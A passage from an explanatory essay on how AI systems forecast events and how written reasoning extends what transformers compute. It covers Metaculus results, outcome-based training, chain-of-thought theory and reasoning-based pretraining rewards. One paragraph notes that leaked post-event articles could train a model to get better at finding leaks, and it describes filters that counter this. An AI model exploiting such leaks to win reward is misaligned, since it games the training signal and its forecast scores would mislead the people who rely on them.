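Metaculus bases these scores on log loss. On yes-or-no questions, 100 points correspond to 1 nat, so the bots' deficit fell from about 0.29 bits per question in mid-2025 to 0.004 in summer 2026. The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The result depended heavily on which bots were included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

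In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a weaker comparison than the contest with the professionals. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, called such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's main advantage over human forecasters is how much research and analysis it can do in a short time. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

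These systems search the news, and some combine models from several companies. Their scores therefore measure how much of an event one can predict from the public record with a lot of work. A base model predicting the next word of a report has only its parameters and the preceding text.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of reports

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting. They give it a question and material from before a certain date, have it produce a probability, and reward it according to what happened. The best answer is the same calibrated guess that log loss favours, but the whole reward depends on the outcome. When a model trains on an ordinary 500-token report, only one or two tokens concern who won, and the rest of the loss comes from predicting the wording. In forecasting training, the input is also supposed to stop before anyone knows the outcome.

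*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested this on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, along with news headlines up to the date of each forecast. It reports that its model was more accurate and better calibrated than frontier reasoning models of the time. Later in 2025, Chandak and colleagues scaled up the approach with OpenForecaster. According to *AlphaBet* (2026), OpenForecaster uses questions derived from news stories and a stored collection of articles instead of live search. *AlphaBet* trains a system to forecast the same event from several dates as evidence comes in.

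The clearest comparison with pretraining is *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open pretrained model, on the outcomes of real events. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. This suggests that the smaller model had knowledge from pretraining that it wasn't using to produce good probabilities. It doesn't show that training on outcomes could replace pretraining, since a model would need to know a great deal about politics before a few thousand resolved questions could teach it much.

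Outcomes give a noisy signal of how good a forecast was. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% beats one of 70% by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. It takes about 250 such questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that a small model they trained to search for its own evidence finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score. With 265 test questions, that result is best treated as a tie, but the small model cost only about 5% as much to run.

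Leakage could do more harm in this kind of training than in a test. If some searches return articles written after the event, training rewards those searches and the model gets better at finding leaks. Afifi and colleagues filtered results in several layers. They also used each training question only once, so the model gains little from memorising the answer. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leakage by having models predict events that are still open and updating the models when the results arrive. This takes longer, because a forecast about an election two years away can't improve the model until the votes are counted.

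## Does it help if the model can reason before it predicts?

A forecasting system can read and write for several minutes before it gives a probability. In ordinary pretraining, a network has to give its probabilities after a single *forward pass*, one run from the input text to the output. In a 40-layer network, each pass has 40 sequential stages, whether the next token is the last word of a proverb or the first digit of a prime factor.

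A transformer layer can do a great deal in parallel because it combines information from all the earlier tokens at once. But it can use only what the layers below it have already computed. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer text adds parallel computation but never more sequential steps.

A network must therefore do more than one step in some layers if a calculation has more dependent steps than the network has layers. The networks that failed to run rule 30 for 48 steps had at most nine layers, so each layer would have had to do five or six steps. A cell's value after six steps depends on 13 cells of the earlier row, which can form 8,192 patterns. Without a shortcut, a layer needs something like a table with 8,192 entries.

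### What one pass can compute

The theory describes a forward pass as a circuit of simple logic gates. As the input grows, the circuit may get larger, but the longest path through it stays the same length. Some of the gates take a majority vote of their inputs, so the circuit can count. A single pass can therefore compute parity, and the failures on long parities described earlier are failures of training.

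A transformer that answers immediately probably can't solve some other problems at every input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several that it can't solve if standard conjectures about circuits hold, such as simulating a machine that moves among a fixed set of states according to what it reads.

Suppose a text describes a conjuror repeatedly rearranging five cups, then gives their final order. A reader can work out that order by keeping track of the cups after each move. He et al. trained small transformers on an abstract version of this task, with 8 to 128 moves drawn from the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. Networks that wrote down the running result after every move answered correctly at every length. Those that had to answer immediately did well on short sequences but no better than guessing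 on long ones, though deeper networks handled longer sequences. Guessing uniformly among the 60 possible orders gives a loss of 5.9 bits, even though the text fully determines the answer.

The theory concerns what happens as texts get longer without limit, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. A network could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 200 moves this takes eight rounds, which a 40-layer network could in principle carry out. However, training may not find this method.

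### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can therefore do 1,000 passes in sequence, each using the output of the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this extends what a model can compute for an input of *n* tokens.

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
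|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more, but still only what a computer with very little memory can |
| Proportional to *n* | Any finite-state machine, including the one that tracks the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. To read a memory cell, it looks back to the token that last changed that cell. The construction needs a slightly generalised transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows a related result, that polynomially many steps are enough to evaluate any circuit of polynomial size.

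These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The number of steps can also be impractically large. In the experiment with five-digit primes, the network that was given the product first had a loss of 8.41 nats, or about 12 bits, on the larger prime. A model that could write out steps before predicting might divide the product by one prime after another, which would take about 3,200 divisions on average. At 20 tokens per division, it would write 64,000 tokens to remove 12 bits of loss. Better factoring methods need only a few hundred steps for numbers of this size, but the model would need to have learned one and carry it out without a mistake.

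### Working before the answer and after it

Written steps can also make a computation easier to learn. Suppose a text gives 30 random bits and then the parity of 15 of them. The network gets almost no useful signal until it has found nearly all 15 positions. If the text instead prints the running parity after each relevant bit, the first printed value is a copy of one bit, and each later value depends only on the previous value and one new bit. The network then has to learn fourteen two-bit parities instead of one fifteen-bit parity, and it makes progress with each one it learns.

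Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved a general version of this in 2022, for problems that break down into simple subproblems. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the training text supplies the intermediate parities.

Real text only sometimes includes the steps that lead to an answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity using a mixture of examples with and without these steps. The model first goes through ordinary next-token training, then reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. In one version of the reinforcement learning, the model generates many outputs, the training program discards those with the wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest.

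This filtering favours outputs that show working. Suppose the model writes out the steps 10% of the time and is always right when it does. The rest of the time it guesses, and half of its guesses are right. The filter keeps all the outputs with working and half of the others. If the model learns to reproduce the new proportions each round, the odds of showing working double every time, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. After seven rounds, the model shows its working 93% of the time. Next-token training alone would have left the share at 10%, because it trains the model to match the text it is given.

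Written steps help the network predict an answer only if they come before it. If "The parity is odd" appears before the calculation, the network has to predict "odd" in a single pass. It can still learn the individual steps from such a page and use them in text where the working comes first. Textbooks often put the working first, while abstracts and headlines give the result before the evidence. A table of products and factors contains no working, so a network trained on it has nowhere to write down intermediate results.

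### Removing a model's written reasoning

Developers now train many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. He et al. tested how much open models of this kind, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, depend on this reasoning. They let each model write its reasoning on competition mathematics problems, then erased the reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

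That is probably an overestimate of how much of this mathematics is beyond a single pass. These models have had little practice answering without a chain of reasoning and a lot of practice answering after one, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity. Nobody knows the best accuracy a fixed-depth circuit could reach on these problems.

He and colleagues also shuffled the reasoning instead of erasing it. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as removing all the reasoning. When they kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The last pass evidently does little more than read off a result that the earlier passes produced.

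How much reasoning helps also depends on the questions. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning on two broad collections of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 68.9% with reasoning and 48.4% without. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, its accuracy was 36.1% with reasoning and 32.0% without. This may be because more of the SuperGPQA questions require a specialised fact, which a model can't work out if it never learned it.

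### Thinking before each token of ordinary text

These models reason when someone asks them a question. During pretraining, a model could in principle also write a private thought before it predicts the next token of a web page. Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, had a model generate short thoughts throughout ordinary text and reinforced the ones that made the following text more likely.

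In 2025, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had a model reconstruct the thinking that might lie behind existing text, then trained a model on the text and the reconstructed thoughts together. A thought reconstructed with the whole passage in view can contain information that a reader would not have had at that point. On the hash page, for example, the thought could include the hidden sentence.

Dong and colleagues' method, reinforcement pre-training, avoids this because the model sees only the preceding text. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model picks positions in the solutions in advance, skipping tokens that are easy to predict. At each chosen position, the larger model writes eight separate thoughts, each ending in a guess at what comes next. A guess that matches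 the real text earns a reward of 1 and any other guess earns 0, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

They then measured how often the model guessed correctly on held-out solutions. They grouped the tokens by how uncertain the original model was about them, and each harder group was a subset of the easier ones.

| Tokens | Original model, answering immediately | Original model, thinking first | After training, thinking first |
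|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Medium | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Hard | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

The middle column shows that extra thinking doesn't automatically help. The original model had learned to reason to solve problems, so it may have tried to solve the problem instead of predicting how the author's sentence continued. After training, the model that reasoned first was three to four percentage points more accurate in every group than the original model answering immediately. Relative to the original accuracy, the gain was 8% on the easy tokens and 16% on the hard ones.

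Some of that gain may come from practice on the same kind of text. A fairer comparison would be with a model given ordinary next-token training on these solutions that then answered immediately, but Dong and colleagues don't report how accurately such a model predicts tokens.

The all-or-nothing reward also differs from log loss in that it gives no credit for accurate probabilities. Suppose Ortiz, the candidate who leads in the polls, has an 80% chance of winning, and Blake has the other 20%. The model gets the highest average reward by always guessing "Ortiz", and giving Blake a 20% chance adds nothing. The reward therefore suits a calculation with a definite answer better than an event that is still uncertain.

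### Rewarding a thought by the bits it saves

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, base the reward on log loss instead. The model writes a thought *c* after the context, and the reward is

log *p*(next token | context, *c*) − log *p̄*(next token | context),

where *p* is the model's probability after thinking and *p̄* is the probability from a slowly updated average of its recent versions, which doesn't think. The expected reward is exactly the reduction in log loss that the thought brings. For each context the model writes several thoughts, 16 in the main experiments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. There is no separate next-token loss.

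In the election example, a thought that states the poll results and moves the forecast from 50% to 80% has an average reward of 0.28 bits. A thought that raises the forecast to 99% has an average reward of −0.34 bits, because the penalty is large when Blake wins.

The reward also discourages thoughts that strongly favor one side at random. Suppose the race is even, and half of the thoughts lead to a prediction of 90% for Ortiz while the other half lead to 90% for Blake. The average of these predictions is correct and has a loss of 1 bit. But the reward scores each thought separately, and the average loss of the separate predictions is 1.74 bits. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected reward is never more than the improvement from averaging the predictions over all possible thoughts.

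They tested the method by continuing to train existing models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. The new method had an advantage in that comparison, because writing thoughts takes much more computation per token. In a separate test with equal computation, the thinking model trained on 170 million tokens and scored 43.4%, while the ordinary one trained on 6 billion tokens and scored 38.0%. The method also helped when the models trained on web pages. After both kinds of model had the same further training in reasoning, the lead was smaller, at 42.5% to 39.9%.

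Thoughts were useful only when the token limit was high enough. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average score was only 11.5%, far below the model's score before any of this training. It rose to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and doubling the limit again added almost nothing.

These are scores on exam questions, so they show that the models became better at reasoning, but not how many bits a thought saves on a typical news report or results section, or which types of token benefit. The compute required is also a serious obstacle at the scale of pretraining. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one randomly chosen token per document. If a model wrote 16 thoughts of 1,000 tokens before every token of a trillion-token collection, it would write 16 quadrillion tokens.

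### Rule 54 with the intermediate rows

Reasoning can change what a network learns, as well as how well it predicts. Finzi and colleagues tested this on rule 54, the cellular automaton whose travelling patterns a network can learn to recognise. Some networks directly predicted the row 64 steps ahead, while "looped" ones first predicted 1, 3, 7 or 15 evenly spaced intermediate rows, with each row added to the input for the next. The training text contained the correct intermediate rows, so the looped networks were shown this method and did not have to discover it.

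At small computing budgets, the looped networks did worse because they used computation on the extra rows without being able to simulate the steps between them. Above a certain budget, the looped network with 15 intermediate rows did better. The combined length of the model and the data encoded with it dropped sharply, and so did the epiplexity, the part that describes the model. Finzi and colleagues think the network had probably learned to simulate the rule directly, which takes a much shorter program than storing a catalogue of patterns.

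Networks with fewer intermediate rows had no advantage over the direct ones. With 15 intermediate rows, each row is four steps after the last, and a cell depends on only nine cells of the earlier row, which can form 512 patterns. With seven, each row is eight steps after the last, and a cell depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072 patterns. Written steps evidently help only when each one is small enough for the network to compute in a single pass.

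If a short simulation gives the answer, a network that can reason may therefore learn less about the text's regularities than one that can't. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where nobody has a short program that generates the text. A model can't predict a jury's verdict by simulating the jurors from their starting state, so it still has to learn how trials usually go.

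### Hidden facts and one-way functions

Written reasoning does not let a model reverse one-way functions. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if a transformer reads *n* tokens and writes *t* tokens, an ordinary computer can simulate it in time that grows roughly as *t*² + *n*². If *t* is polynomial in *n*, this is an efficient algorithm, so it can't reverse a one-way function.

A model could still use its reasoning to test candidate strings. Writing out one SHA-256 calculation might take 10,000 tokens, because it has 64 rounds of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. With a million tokens before each prediction, a model could test about 100 candidates. Each bit of loss saved doubles the number of candidates to test, so testing 100 would reduce the loss on a random 128-bit string by six to seven bits.

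Reasoning doesn't supply hidden facts either. In the caffeine example, a short written calculation could save about six bits on the values of *t* and *p*, but it could not bring the loss on either mean below 5.1 bits.

The forecasting systems that now come close to professional forecasters search the news and reason about what they find before they answer. Searching adds missing facts to the context, which can lower the conditional entropy of the outcome. Reasoning does not change that entropy and can only bring the system's loss closer to it.
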